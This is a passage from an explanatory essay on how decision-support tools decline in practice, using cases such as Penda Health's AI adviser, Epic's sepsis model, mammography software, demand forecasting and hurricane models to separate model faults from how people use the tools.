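Cheng and Chouldechova (2022), in *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, compared 11 hotline workers who had done the job before the tool arrived with 16 who started afterwards. For each extra point on the displayed score, the chance of an investigation rose by about 0.8 percentage points among the experienced workers and 1.1 among the newer ones. The newer workers therefore followed the score slightly more closely, but the two groups did not differ significantly in how well they corrected for the fault.

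This kind of comparison assumes that new and experienced staff handle similar cases and differ in no other important way. In Allegheny, the average scores were similar, but supervisors said they sometimes gave more complex cases to experienced workers. Cheng and Chouldechova also lacked good enough outcome data to tell which group made better decisions. The newer workers may have relied on the tool too much, or the experienced ones too little. The experienced workers had used the tool for at least as long, so the comparison can't separate the effect of learning the job without it from the effect of using it for longer.

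### Matching patterns to causes

A hospital can narrow down the cause of a decline by checking the records in order: the tool's inputs, its scores, the alerts on the screen, the decisions and the outcomes. If one step changes while everything that feeds into it stays the same, the cause probably lies at that step. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2025) outline a similar approach in *Tracing Distribution Shifts with Causal System Maps*. The approach is still a proposal, and it may leave the cause undetermined.

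Some common patterns point to a likely cause but leave others open:

| Pattern in the records | Likely cause | What it can't exclude |
|---|---|---|
| A sudden fall in team accuracy at every site on an update date | The new model or the software around it | Another change on the same date, such as a new definition of the outcome; users' habits from the old version |
| A sudden fall at one site, while others with the same version are stable | A local data feed, setting or staffing change | A change in that site's patients |
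| A gradual fall among long-term users only | Over-reliance, neglect or lost skill | Harder cases going to experienced staff; the best of them leaving; model errors that new users still catch |
| A gradual fall among new and long-term users alike | Model drift or harder cases | A heavier workload for everyone |
| Scores shift in every patient group at once | A fault in a shared data feed | A widespread event, such as an epidemic |
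| High scores are as common as before, but fewer alerts appear | A broken alert rule | A deliberate change to the alert threshold |
| Overrides rise, and more of the rejected alerts are true | Alert fatigue | A heavier workload; true alerts that have become harder to recognize |
| Overrides rise, and fewer of all alerts are true | A worse model or a change in cases | Successful treatment that makes true alerts look false |
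| Results fall during outages but not at other times | Lost skill, or staff waiting for alerts that don't come | Outages that happen at busier times or cut off other information |

Looking at several patterns in the records together can rule out more causes. Suppose accuracy falls gradually among long-term users, and managers suspect that these users are getting harder cases. The hospital can compare new and long-term users on cases with similar scores and diagnoses. If long-term users are still less accurate, the mix of cases is a less likely explanation, though supervisors may still be assigning cases by something that isn't in the records. The hospital could then look at weeks when it assigned patients by bed or by shift, which would leave supervisors less room to choose.

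## What do clinical cases show?

Records of real cases are usually incomplete, so people can reasonably disagree over what went wrong. Three clinical tools have enough published evidence to test the rival explanations: an AI adviser in Kenyan clinics, a sepsis warning model in American hospitals, and software that marks suspicious spots on mammograms. People disagree over why these tools brought so little benefit when they seemed accurate. None of them clearly helped at first and then stopped, but the possible causes are much the same.

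### An AI adviser in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health, the Kenyan provider mentioned earlier, runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. Most patients there see a clinical officer, who is not a doctor and has about three years of training. In February 2024, Penda added a tool called AI Consult to its patient records system. The tool sends the notes from a visit to GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, and returns advice on diagnosis and treatment. In the first version, clinicians had to click a button to get this advice.

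In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), Kenyan doctors reviewed 1,469 visits from July to September 2024 in which a clinician had asked the system for detailed advice. The advice on managing the patient matched local guidelines in 99% of visits, but clinicians left their notes unchanged in 62%. The reviewers judged 115 responses harmful, and clinicians had fully or partly adopted 67 of these.

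Leaving the notes alone was often reasonable, since the reviewers had found no safety problem in 63% of the original notes. Clinicians changed nothing in 917 visits. In 362 of these they passed over advice that would have helped, and in the other 555 there was no clear missed opportunity.

The 99% figure also makes the tool look safer than it was. Only 14 responses failed to match the guidelines, so at least 101 of the 115 harmful responses must have matched them fully or mostly. A clinic would put the tool's standalone accuracy at 99% if it measured agreement with guidelines, but at 92% if it counted responses without harmful advice.

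Agweyu and colleagues calculate that clinicians acted on 58% of the harmful advice but only 22% of the beneficial advice. This comparison may be unfair to the clinicians. To benefit from good advice, they had to change their plan, but they could sometimes be counted as adopting bad advice when they left the plan as it was. When the researchers rechecked the 37 most serious cases, most were omissions, such as endorsing a wrong treatment already in the notes. In those cases the clinician and the tool may have made the same mistake. The review also had no comparison group, so it can't show how the same clinicians would have done without the tool.

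Some of the neglect probably began with the tool's errors. It flagged a blood oxygen level of 95% as abnormal, although that is normal at Nairobi's altitude. It also read "FGC", which clinicians used for "fair general condition", as "female genital circumcision". *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* adds that the tool mistook a local cough syrup for an antibiotic and sometimes recommended drugs that weren't available in Kenya. The reviewers found invented or inaccurate content in only 3.4% of responses, but clinicians said advice unsuited to local conditions had reduced their confidence in the tool.

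### The same model with more support

In January 2025 Penda introduced a second version, which checks the notes automatically as the clinician fills them in. It shows a green mark if it finds no problem, a yellow one for moderate concerns, and a red pop-up for serious ones. Clinicians must acknowledge a red alert but don't have to follow it.

Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied its introduction at 15 of the clinics. Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians. For the other half it ran silently, so the researchers could see which alerts would have appeared. (OpenAI funded the study, and several of the researchers worked for OpenAI or Penda.)

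Penda tracked how often a visit ended with a red alert unresolved. At first this happened in 35–40% of visits, whether or not clinicians could see the alerts. One reason the alerts made little difference was that the tool had slowed down under heavy use and its advice arrived late. Penda's engineers cut the average response time to under three seconds. From March, managers also coached clinicians and showed them how they compared with their colleagues. The share of visits with unresolved alerts then fell to 20% among clinicians who could see the alerts and stayed at about 40% among the rest.

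Independent doctors rated a sample of the visits without knowing who had the tool. In the first month, clinicians with the tool made 4.3% fewer treatment errors than those without it, a difference that could be due to chance. In the following seven weeks they made 12.7% fewer (95% interval 6.8% to 18.3%). The model was GPT-4o throughout, so a weak model is unlikely to explain the poor start. But Penda had also adjusted the prompts and alert thresholds during the first month, so the study can't separate the effects of better software from those of coaching. Penda could have separated them by coaching only half the clinicians who had the tool.

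One death shows why it matters to record what users see. In the first month, an infant with vomiting, fever and low blood oxygen died after a visit in which the tool produced several red alerts, including advice to give oxygen. Red alerts didn't always appear on screen at that time, and Penda wasn't yet recording whether clinicians acknowledged them, so it is unclear whether the clinician ignored the warnings or never saw them.

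### A trial that found no clear benefit

In a larger test of patients' outcomes that began in April 2025, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the second version of the tool (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*). They counted treatment failures within 14 days, including returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care and having a missed diagnosis. Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds ratio was 0.77 (95% interval 0.55 to 1.08).

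The raw percentages slightly favor working without the tool, but the adjusted result favors the tool. The mix of clinics differed between patients seen with and without the tool, with one clinic supplying 23% of the first group and only 9% of the second. If treatment failed more often at clinics like this one, the raw comparison would make the tool look worse than it was.

The trial failed to show a benefit, but this doesn't mean that the tool had none. The researchers had planned for a large effect, a halving of treatment failures from 2% to 1%. Their results are compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. Nor do they show a decline over time, because there was no earlier benefit on this measure to compare them with. Results from the earlier studies can't fill this gap, since the tool and the measures were different:

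| | Review, 2024 | Rollout, early 2025 | Trial, mid-2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| How clinicians got advice | By clicking a button | Automatically | Automatically |
| Comparison group | None | Clinicians whose alerts stayed hidden | Clinicians without the tool |
| Encouragement to use it | Training and peer support | Coaching and personal feedback from March | No extra incentives |
| How clinicians responded | Changed nothing in 62% of visits | Left red alerts unresolved in 20% of visits by the end | Did not follow 23% of reviewed red alerts |

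Bad advice in the red alerts is unlikely to be the main reason for the trial's result. Expert reviewers examined 1,000 of these alerts and rated the advice as safe and appropriate, or mostly so, in 91.8%. Clinicians fully followed the advice in 19.5% and partly followed it in another 57.3%. The reviewers thought 71.6% of the clinicians' decisions about the advice were unjustified, so neglect of the advice may well have reduced the benefit. But the reviewers looked only at red alerts, so they couldn't tell how often the tool had shown a green mark when the clinician was making a mistake.

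The result could also have arisen without any serious fault in the tool or its use. Many common infections clear up whatever the clinician does, so better decisions might prevent few treatment failures. Reviewers did rate the diagnoses and treatment plans of clinicians with the tool more highly. The trial would also understate the tool's benefit if the clinicians without it had learned from the first version, which many of them had probably used in 2024.

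There is some evidence of such learning. In the rollout that Korom and colleagues studied, the share of visits in which the tool's first response was red fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians who could see the alerts, but stayed at 45–50% among the others. Clinicians may have become better at their work, or only better at writing notes that avoided a red response.

A trial with three groups of clinicians could help settle the matter. The tool would run silently for the first group and show alerts to the other two, one of which would also receive coaching. Researchers would then compare outcomes among patients who had a red alert, whether or not anyone saw it. Suppose the coached clinicians followed more of the advice. If their patients also did better, neglect had been a large part of the problem; if not, the advice probably has little effect on this outcome. Such a trial would have to be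 very large. According to Agweyu and colleagues, even a two-group trial could need more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest effect on rare events such as death or hospital admission.

### The Epic sepsis model

In 2018, Epic Systems, a large American supplier of patient records software, released a sepsis model that hundreds of hospitals adopted. The model gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 several times an hour. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan. The AUC was 0.63, far below what Epic had reported.

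The two sides were partly measuring different things. In Michigan Medicine's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic wasn't wrong in its analysis but had defined the onset and timing of sepsis differently. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, showed how much the timing matters. They examined 77,582 stays at the same hospital and changed only which scores they counted:

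| Scores counted | AUC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before the criteria and before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Signs of treatment included orders for antibiotics, fluids, blood cultures or a lactate test. In 85% of sepsis cases, at least one sign came before the patient met the criteria. The model used antibiotics as one of its inputs, so a doctor who suspected sepsis and prescribed them could raise the patient's score. The alert that followed would add little to what the doctor already suspected.

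Some of the drop from 0.62 to 0.47 comes from the difficulty of predicting sepsis earlier, rather than from losing these clues. Kamran and colleagues built a simple model that ignored clinicians' orders, and its AUC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. A rough comparison of the two models suggests that about 0.09 of the Epic model's 0.15 drop comes from earlier and scarcer data, and the other 0.06 from its dependence on what clinicians had done.

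Before treatment began, the model's scores at this hospital were no better than chance, and 19 of every 20 patients it flagged didn't have sepsis. Staff therefore can't have been ignoring good early warnings, and training them to respond to more alerts would mainly have produced more unnecessary checks. Drift can't explain the difference between 0.87 and 0.47, since both figures come from the same model and hospital stays.

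In reply, an Epic spokesperson told Becker's Hospital Review that other organizations had studied the same model in clinical settings with different workflows and had published evidence that it improved patients' outcomes. Outcomes are a different question from standalone accuracy, and a model with poor accuracy can still help a team. For example, an alert that arrives after a doctor has ordered a blood test might still speed up treatment if it also reaches a pharmacist.

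A randomized trial in a Cleveland emergency department supports this possibility. Tarabichi and colleagues (2022) sent the model's alerts to doctors and pharmacists for some patients and withheld them for others. Patients typically received antibiotics after 2.3 hours with the alerts and 3.0 hours without them. But the trial covered only one department, and Kamran and colleagues cite another study that found no improvement in the time to antibiotics.

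The model's performance also varies with a hospital's patients. Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a comparison of nine hospitals in which the model did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common. Good results in an emergency department therefore don't contradict poor ones at a large hospital that treats complicated cases.

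### A better version of the sepsis model

Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can adjust using records of their own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 visits at four American health systems. Staff saw alerts from the new version while the old one ran silently on the same patients. The AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 for the new version and from 0.65 to 0.84 for the old. When the researchers counted only scores from before clinicians showed signs of suspecting sepsis, the new version's AUC ranged from 0.80 to 0.90.

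Both versions scored the same patients, so sicker patients or careless staff can't explain why the old version did worse. The new one may have had an advantage, though, because only its alerts could prompt staff to order cultures and antibiotics, and these orders were part of the study's definition of sepsis. The rate of sepsis stayed about the same after the switch, so any such advantage was probably small.

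Even the better version could cause alert fatigue. At a threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. Staff would handle 21 to 35 alerts for each one that was followed by sepsis within 12 hours. This version's AUC also fell sharply when Tuttle and colleagues measured it hour by hour.

A sepsis alert may come too late even if it comes before the patient meets a formal definition of sepsis. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians read descriptions based on eight real cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics 7.0 hours before the patient met a standard definition that developers often use to train models. Correct alerts from Epic's second version typically came 10.3 hours before that point at one health system but 1.9 hours before at another. However, clinicians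 may act sooner on a written case than on a busy ward. At the second health system, the alerts typically came 1.4 hours before staff showed any sign of suspecting sepsis.

Wong and colleagues didn't measure whether patients did better with the new version. Researchers could test whether the alerts help by randomly showing or hiding them for similar patients, then comparing how soon patients receive antibiotics and how many die. The four health systems already depended on sepsis alerts, so they would probably be reluctant to hide them. They could instead randomly assign which version's alerts staff see. That would show whether the more accurate version leads to better care, but not whether either version is better than having no alerts.

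### Computer-aided mammography

Software that marks suspicious spots on mammograms spread through American clinics after the Food and Drug Administration approved it in 1998. Radiologists were supposed to read the images first, then recheck the areas the software had marked. These systems were much older than the AI in the German screening study.

Two large American studies found no benefit. *Influence of Computer-Aided Detection on Performance of Screening Mammography* (Fenton et al., 2007) examined 429,345 mammograms from 43 facilities, seven of which adopted computer-aided detection during the study. Radiologists at those seven found 4.15 cancers per 1,000 mammograms before adoption and 4.20 after. The share of women without cancer whom they cleared fell from 90.2% to 87.2%, and the biopsy rate rose by about a fifth.

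*Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman et al., 2015) compared about 496,000 digital mammograms read with computer-aided detection software and 130,000 read without it. Radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 mammograms in both groups. They caught 85.3% of cancers with the software and 87.3% without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

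The software may have been too weak, marking too many harmless spots and too few cancers that radiologists would otherwise have missed. Or it may have marked those cancers and radiologists dismissed the marks. Nishikawa and colleagues (2012), in *Clinically Missed Cancer*, found evidence that radiologists dismissed correct marks. Eight radiologists read 300 old mammograms, 66 of which showed cancers missed in ordinary practice. On average, they ignored 71% of the software's correct marks.

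So the software could find some cancers that radiologists had overlooked. But these cancers were unusually difficult, since someone had already missed each of them, and they may have been hard to recognize even when marked. Cancer was also far more common in this test than in ordinary screening. Suppose that in practice radiologists miss one cancer in every 1,000 mammograms, and the software marks it along with two harmless spots on every mammogram. The radiologist then has to pick out one useful mark from about 2,000. Dismissing a mark is nearly always correct, so when radiologists ignore a correct one, the software's false marks may be largely the reason.

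Radiologists did not ignore the marks completely, either. In the study by Fenton and colleagues, they called back more healthy women after the software arrived, which would be unlikely if they had paid no attention to it. In the later study by Lehman and colleagues, radiologists correctly cleared almost the same share of healthy women with and without the software. They may have learned to dismiss false marks by then, or newer software may have produced fewer of them.

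Some radiologists may have relied on the software too much. Lehman and colleagues looked separately at those who had read mammograms both with and without it, and these radiologists were less likely to catch a cancer when they used it (odds ratio 0.53, 95% interval 0.29 to 0.97). Because the comparison is within the same people, weaker radiologists choosing to use the software can't explain the result, though differences between the patients or clinics might. If the software was the cause, radiologists may have searched less carefully where it had left no mark, and urging them to pay more attention to the marks wouldn't correct that.

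Neither of the large studies could link each missed cancer to what the software had marked. To settle the dispute, researchers would need to store the software's marks for every mammogram and randomly choose when radiologists see them. If most of the missed cancers had visible marks, radiologists were dismissing correct advice. Testing a version with fewer false marks on the same radiologists would help show why, as it did in colonoscopy. If radiologists missed more unmarked cancers with the software's output visible than with it hidden, they were relying on it too much. If the software rarely marked the cancers that radiologists missed on their own, it could not have helped much, however they used it.

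## What do forecasting cases show?

In the clinical cases, staff treated patients the tool had flagged, so nobody could see what would have happened otherwise. Forecasts are usually easier to check. A hurricane's path doesn't depend on the forecast, so researchers can compare both a model's forecast and a forecaster's revision with the path the storm took. They can then tell from the records whether the revision made the forecast worse, without running a trial.

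### Forecast value added

Businesses call this comparison *forecast value added*. Gilliland (2013), in *FVA*, defines it as the change in a measure of forecasting performance due to a particular step or person. For each product and period, a company needs the software's forecast, the final forecast after managers have changed it, the actual sales, and a naive forecast, which usually assumes that sales will be the same as in the previous period. In Gilliland's example, the average error is 50% for the naive forecast, 40% for the software's and 42% for the final one, so the managers' changes increased the error by two percentage points after the software had reduced it by ten.

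The same arithmetic can help to locate a decline. Suppose a company's final forecasts were off by 36% on average last year and 44% this year. With invented figures, three different causes could look like this:

| | Naive error | Software error | Final error | Points removed by software | Points removed by managers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last year | 50% | 40% | 36% | 10 | 4 |
| This year, if demand became harder to predict | 58% | 48% | 44% | 10 | 4 |
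| This year, if the software got worse | 50% | 48% | 44% | 2 | 4 |
| This year, if managers' changes got worse | 50% | 40% | 44% | 10 | −4 |

Real figures are rarely this tidy. When software gets worse, it leaves more errors for managers to correct, so their contribution may rise even if their judgement hasn't improved. The method also has no unaided baseline, because nobody records what the managers would have forecast without the software. So although a negative figure for managers suggests that they should leave the software's forecast alone, it doesn't show that the software has stopped helping them.

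Averages can also hide products that the software forecasts badly. Gilliland reports that at the consumer goods company Newell Rubbermaid, the software beat the naive forecast by five points on average, and managers' changes lost two. But for many products the software did considerably worse than the naive forecast, and those products needed a different fix.

Acting on a forecast can still change the outcome, as it does on a ward. A shop that expects to sell 50 coats and orders 50 can't sell more, even if customers want 80, so its sales records may make a poor forecast look accurate.

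### Adjusting demand forecasts

Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009), in *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, collected more than 60,000 forecasts and outcomes from four companies. At three of the companies, planners' adjustments improved accuracy on average. Large adjustments tended to help most, while small ones often reduced accuracy. Upward adjustments were much less likely to improve a forecast than downward ones, and were more often in the wrong direction.

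Raising forecasts cancelled most of the accuracy that planners gained by lowering them. *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting* (Fildes and Goodwin, 2007) reports that adjustments at the three manufacturers cut the average percentage error by 3.6 points, and that downward adjustments alone would have cut it by more than 20. Fildes and Goodwin blame optimism, some of it from colleagues in sales. They also suggest that planners need a good reason to risk a large change but may make small ones just to show that they are doing their job.

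Planners at the fourth company, a retailer, were often estimating how much stock the shops needed to avoid running out, which is higher than the most likely level of sales. Their increases looked terrible when scored as sales forecasts, with the average error going from 32% to 65%. But a planner who changed 500 units to 550 may have agreed with the software that 500 was the likeliest figure. Scoring a nurse's decision to call a doctor against a tool that predicts deterioration has the same problem. The retailer still had a fault to fix, since other managers could easily mistake the planners' figures for expected sales.

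The retailer's forecasts also make the evidence look larger than it is. *Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2006) lists 66,068 forecasts, 84% of them from the retailer. Planners adjusted only 19% of the total, so the findings about adjustments come from about 12,500 forecasts.

A later analysis, *Forecast value added in demand planning* (Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets, 2025), is less favorable to planners. It combined about 147,000 forecasts from six studies and found that planners' adjustments typically improved accuracy for only just over half of products. It found little evidence that planners made good use of information the software lacked. Correcting the adjusted forecasts for their usual bias improved them, so a company with this problem may be able to improve its forecasts without changing the model or retraining anyone.

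### Overrides and profit

A company can measure forecast errors from its records, but it often cannot measure how an override affected profit, because it never learns what the rejected choice would have earned. *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) describes a trial that addressed this problem at a car parts retailer, where buyers had been rejecting more than half of the algorithm's suggestions. For 12 months, the company followed the buyers' overrides in one randomly chosen group of stores and ignored them in another.

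Buyers' overrides of the algorithm reduced profit by 5.77% overall but raised it by more than 23% for parts new to the market, according to George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021). New parts have no sales history for an algorithm to learn from, but buyers hear about them from suppliers. The net effect was negative because most of the parts were older.

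A second experiment, at a spare parts chain, had the opposite overall result. In *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*, Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele (2025) let merchants change the demand forecast that went into an inventory algorithm, and profit was 4.92% higher than with full automation. Changing an input may work better than overriding a decision because the algorithm still does the rest of the calculation. But the two experiments differed in other ways, so comparing them doesn't test this explanation.

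New products again stood out. In their web appendix, the researchers report that merchants cut the mean squared error of forecasts for new products from 5.98 to 2.35, while for established products it barely moved, from 2.26 to 2.25. The appendix also sets out when an adjustment can reduce random error. If ε is the algorithm's error and η is the merchant's change, the variance of the final error is

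var(ε) + var(η) + 2 cov(ε, η).

The change helps only if cov(ε, η) is below −½ var(η). Merchants must lower forecasts that are too high, and raise those that are too low, reliably enough to outweigh the noise they add. In the experiment, var(η) was 2,361 and the covariance was −2,065, so the variance fell by 1,768. A planner whose small changes are unrelated to the algorithm's errors only adds noise, and even one with useful information can make forecasts worse if the noise outweighs it.

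Good and bad overrides can also cancel out. At Zalando, a European online fashion retailer, an algorithm sets prices and managers can override it with a larger discount. In *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing*, Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues (2024) first tested only overrides that the company's software ranked in the bottom half. Blocking these at random cut sales by 65% but raised profit by 237%. Managers had been choosing the same discount in every country, while the algorithm could vary it by country.

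In a second experiment, with about 650,000 products, blocking all overrides had no significant effect on profit. Blocking only the better half of them reduced profit, while blocking only the worse half seemed to raise it, though the increase could have been chance. A manager who looked only at the average would have concluded that overrides made no difference. Both experiments lasted about two weeks, which was too short to show whether the discounts helped clear stock by the end of the season.

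### Forecasting with language models

A person who forecasts with a language model may gain from its predictions, from the facts it supplies or from thinking longer. In *AI-Augmented Predictions* (2024), Schoenegger, Park and colleagues gave 991 people questions about future events. Some could consult a model instructed to forecast well, and others one instructed to be overconfident and neglect base rates. A control group used a weaker model that gave no predictions. Both stronger models improved accuracy by 24% to 28% compared with the control group, so good advice may not have been the main cause. But when the researchers excluded one unusual question, the gains were 41% with the model instructed to forecast well and 29% with the overconfident one.

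*AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026) isolates the language model's contribution by having some participants in a lab experiment make inventory decisions with a conventional algorithm's recommendation, and others with one that a language model has revised. *Bridging the Last Mile of Time Series Forecasting with LLM Agents* (2026) gives the planner's job to a language model, which has to support each adjustment with evidence. A record of that evidence would make bad adjustments easier to trace. None of the four companies that Fildes and Goodwin observed kept an effective record of its planners' reasons.

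### Hurricanes: when the tool overtakes its users

Forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center consult many models before issuing each storm's official forecast, which they do every six hours. In 2025 these included AI models for the first time, among them one from Google DeepMind. The official forecasts of storms' paths have improved since then, but DeepMind's have often been more accurate.

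To separate hard storms from bad forecasts, the center compares its errors with those of a simple formula based on past storms and the current storm's recent behavior. *Skill* is the percentage by which a forecast improves on this baseline:

skill = 100 × (baseline error − forecast error) ÷ baseline error

Official forecasts of Atlantic storm strength had much larger errors than usual in 2025 because the storms were harder to predict, not because the forecasters had become worse. Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026), in *Forecast Verification Report*, found errors 40–50% above the five-year average for forecasts 60 to 120 hours ahead. But the baseline's errors had risen by as much as 90%, and skill, which measures improvement over that baseline, stayed near its record.

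Forecasts of storms' paths were more accurate than the five-year average in both the Atlantic and the eastern Pacific. In the eastern Pacific, errors fell by 15–30% to record lows from one to five days ahead. Part of this drop came from storms that were easier to forecast, since the baseline's errors were also 5–15% lower at most ranges. DeepMind's model still slightly beat the official forecast in the Atlantic from 12 to 72 hours ahead, and beat it in the eastern Pacific from two to five days ahead. By September 6, 2026, its lead at five days had reached as much as 30%, according to Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026). DeepMind's model and the official forecast were about equally accurate on storm strength.

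The 2025 comparison used only forecasts that were available in time to consult, so forecasters could have predicted paths more accurately on average by copying DeepMind's forecasts. They couldn't have known this at the start of the season. Trusting AI models in general would have been a mistake. Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026) reports that the European weather center's AI model predicted paths very well in 2025 but showed almost no skill on storm strength.

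That excuse is weaker in 2026, after a full season of results. Forecasters' other explanation is that they deliberately give up some accuracy for consistency. Officials deciding whether to evacuate a coast need a forecast that doesn't swing back and forth every six hours. When Hurricane Lowell passed Hawaii in September 2026, DeepMind's forecasts had the lowest errors overall, but their predicted path jumped around much more than the official one. James Franklin, a former branch chief at the center, thought the official forecast had settled on the right path sooner.

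One storm is weak evidence, and DeepMind did better on others. In October 2026, conventional models first predicted that Hurricane Isaias would head towards southeastern Louisiana, while DeepMind correctly predicted the western Florida Panhandle (Meszaros, 2026, *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*). Cangialosi and colleagues show that official forecasts were steadier than those of several models from 2023 to 2025, but they don't name DeepMind among those models.

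In the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett*, Hogsett says the official forecast is more skillful than any individual model. The National Hurricane Center's own figures for 2025 contradict this for storm paths. Hogsett is more convincing when he says that forecasters are needed to judge conflicting models and explain the risks to the public, work that average error doesn't measure.

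The center could test the consistency explanation by averaging DeepMind's last few forecasts for each storm. If this average were as steady as the official forecast and still more accurate, forecasters would be losing accuracy for some other reason, probably by relying on DeepMind too little. DeepMind may well still be improving the official forecast, but there is no version made without it to compare against.

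### Google Flu Trends

Google Flu Trends, launched in 2008, used people's searches to estimate how many Americans were seeing a doctor with flu-like illness. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published its own figures a week or two later, so anyone could check the estimates. In the winter of 2012–13, Google's estimate reached about twice the CDC's figure. Google stopped publishing estimates in 2015.

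In *The Parable of Google Flu* (2014), Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues found that Google Flu Trends' estimates were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011. They also compared these estimates with those of a simple model that used only older CDC figures and the time of year. The average error was 0.486 for Flu Trends, 0.311 for the simple model and 0.232 for the two combined. Flu Trends was therefore less accurate than the simple model but still contained useful information.

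The size of the error is well documented, but its cause is disputed. Google pointed to heavy news coverage of flu that winter, which could have led healthy people to search for it. Lazer and colleagues replied that the overestimates had begun much earlier, and they suspected changes to the search service. In 2011 Google had begun to suggest related searches, and in early 2012 it began to show possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms. Both changes could have increased flu searches even if no more people had flu.

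The model may also have been fragile from the start. Its developers chose from 50 million search terms to fit 1,152 data points, so some terms probably matched past flu seasons by chance or because they were also popular in winter. This would help explain why the model missed the first wave of swine flu in spring 2009.

The people searching weren't using Flu Trends to make decisions, so a change in their habits counts as a change in the model's inputs. Google could have tested its explanation against Lazer's by separating the searches people typed from the suggested searches they clicked. If only the clicked searches had risen, the search service would be the more likely cause. Outsiders couldn't run this test because Google hadn't released the search records or the full list of terms.

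### Zillow's home-buying program

Zillow, an American property website, began buying homes in 2018 to renovate and resell. To make an offer, it had to predict what a home would sell for several months later. In the third quarter of 2021 it bought 9,680 homes and sold 3,032. That November it announced it would close the program and cut about a quarter of its staff. It also wrote down the value of its homes by $304 million, because it had paid more for them than it now expected to get.

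These facts aren't in dispute, but the explanation for them is. Rich Barton, then Zillow's chief executive, blamed the difficulty of forecasting home prices. Press reports at the time, based partly on unnamed insiders, put more of the blame on managers. They said Zillow had been buying too few homes early in 2021, so managers raised offers above the values its algorithm and analysts had suggested, and gave analysts less freedom to question prices. Shareholders made similar allegations in a lawsuit.

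The company's records could help decide between these accounts if they kept the model's prediction separate from any later additions. Suppose Zillow expected to resell a home for $420,000 and got $390,000. If the model had predicted $420,000, the whole $30,000 error would have come from the model. If the model had predicted $400,000 and managers had added $20,000 to meet a buying target, only $10,000 of the error would have come from the model. In the second case, a better model would not have removed the pressure to overpay.

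Even a model that is right on average can lead a company to overpay, because owners know more about their homes than the model does. Suppose two homes look identical in the data and the model values both at $400,000, but one is worth $380,000 because of a damp basement and the other is worth $420,000. If Zillow offers $400,000 for each, only the owner of the damp one is likely to accept. Homes whose owners refuse often sell to someone else at a price on public record, so the model's predictions for those homes can be checked too. If the predictions were about right on average across all the homes that received offers but too high for those Zillow bought, the main fault would be in how the company used them to make offers.

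## Who should answer for the decline?

Better records might show how much of Zillow's loss came from its model and how much from its managers, but not who should answer for it. That depends on what caused the decline, who could have prevented it, and who is legally liable, and these questions can have different answers. If a new virus makes the imaginary hospital's warning tool less accurate, the virus is the cause. The hospital could have prevented much of the harm by checking the tool's results every month and suspending the alerts. But if a patient's family sues a doctor for missing obvious symptoms, the court will judge that doctor's care, whatever happened to the tool.

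### Two causes of one missed patient

Suppose the vendor releases an update without testing it on recent patients, and the new version gives a low score to a patient who is getting worse. A nurse at the end of a double shift accepts the score without examining the patient, who collapses an hour later. Under the *but-for test*, an action is a cause if the outcome would not have happened without it. If the vendor had kept the old version, an alert would have appeared and the nurse would have responded. If the nurse had examined the patient, she would have seen the signs. The update and the missed examination are therefore both causes, and we don't need to choose between the tool and the user for this patient.

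The but-for test fails when something else would have led to the same outcome. *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) gives the example of Suzy, who breaks a bottle with a rock while Billy waits to throw his own if she doesn't. The bottle would have broken anyway, yet Suzy clearly broke it. Under the paper's definition, her throw is a cause because the bottle would not have broken if she had not thrown and Billy had still held on to his rock, as he actually did. By the same reasoning, the vendor's update is a cause even if the hospital would otherwise have bought a rival tool with the same fault.

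Someone can be a cause of harm without deserving much blame. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner measure blame by how much an action raised the chance of the bad outcome, judged from what the person knew or should have known beforehand. For an action *a* and an alternative *b*, the measure starts with

δ = max(0, P(outcome if *a*) − P(outcome if *b*)).

In an invented example, 1 in 100 patients with a low score is deteriorating under the old version, and 2 in 100 are under the update. Nurses examine half of all patients with low scores anyway, and when they examine one who is deteriorating, they notice the problem 80% of the time.

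| Action | Beliefs used | Chance of a missed deterioration | Chance under the alternative | δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse skips the examination | The old version's record | 1.0% | 0.2% | 0.8 points |
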